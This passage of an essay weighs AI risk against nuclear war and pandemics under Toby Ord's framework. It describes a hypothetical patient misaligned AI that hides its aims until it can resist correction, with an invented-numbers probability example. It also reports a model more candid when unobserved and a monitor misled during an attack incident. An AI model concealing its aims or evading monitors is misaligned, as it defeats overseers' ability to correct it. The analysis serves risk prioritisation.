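The most dangerous AI failures may also come without warning. In the August 2026 interview, Ord argued that self-improvement could skip the intermediate systems whose manageable failures people could have learned from. If the models of 2027 were as capable as those he would otherwise expect in 2032, people would have no experience with the versions in between.

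A misaligned system might also avoid small failures if it could recognise that they would lead its developers to correct it. Behaving well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would serve its aims better than misbehaving early. Developers could then learn very little from a clean record. For example, using invented numbers, a new system might have an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 5% chance of being misaligned and patient. Careless systems get through testing without a visible failure 10% of the time, while safe and patient systems always do. After a clean test, the chance that the system is careless falls from 15% to about 2%, but the chance that it is patient rises slightly, from 5% to about 6%.

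Anthropic's assessment contains a small hint of this difficulty. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. That is far from a plan to deceive anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the incidents. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the PyPI attack because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor.

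After 2026, it is too simple to assume that AI risk is sharp, as the critics' imagined defender of AI work did. Reckless behaviour by AI agents has produced warning shots, and companies have acted on some of them. A takeover by a system that hides its aims could still be sharp, and so could any danger that arrives during a sudden jump in abilities.

### Does AI's rank depend on the rule?

AI ranks first in Ord's table on probability alone, even without the rule. Only a very large difference in timing, tractability or funding would close its hundredfold lead over nuclear war and climate change. Anyone who gives AI a high probability partly because an AI catastrophe could be fast and come without warning would count those reasons twice if they also used them to raise its scale.

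The rule could matter more in the comparison with engineered pandemics, because Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is only three times higher, no more than the error he allowed for in each estimate. But the rule doesn't clearly favour AI here. An engineered pandemic could also come soon, and it would almost certainly be sudden, whereas some AI catastrophes would be slow. The best argument for ranking AI higher is that a hidden takeover might not be preceded by smaller ones, while natural pandemics have given people a lot of practice, even if they haven't always learned from it.

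Tractability could easily reverse this order. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is well-defined engineering and policy, such as cleaning indoor air and stockpiling protective equipment. Researchers don't agree on how an AI catastrophe would unfold or how to prevent one. With equal funding for both risks, pandemics would come first if the same percentage increase in resources solved more than three times as much of the pandemic problem as of the AI problem.

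However, uncertainty about how to solve a problem doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning it had seen in the incidents. This suggests that developers can make progress on failures they know about. It is much weaker evidence that they can make progress on failures a system conceals, which may matter most.

AI risk is also becoming less neglected. By 2024 Ord already saw much greater public awareness of the dangers and a shift in government policy towards regulation, and the responses to the 2026 incidents have added to both. If the total work on AI risk grew to three times that on engineered pandemics, and the two were equally tractable, AI would no longer rank above them on Ord's estimates. But more attention doesn't necessarily mean more safety work, since a government newly interested in AI may spend most of its new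 budget on building it.

The growth in attention also matters less if AI arrives early, because new money takes time to produce trained researchers, tested methods and working institutions. That growth therefore weakens the case for extra work aimed at AI in the 2040s more than it weakens the case for work that could help before 2031.
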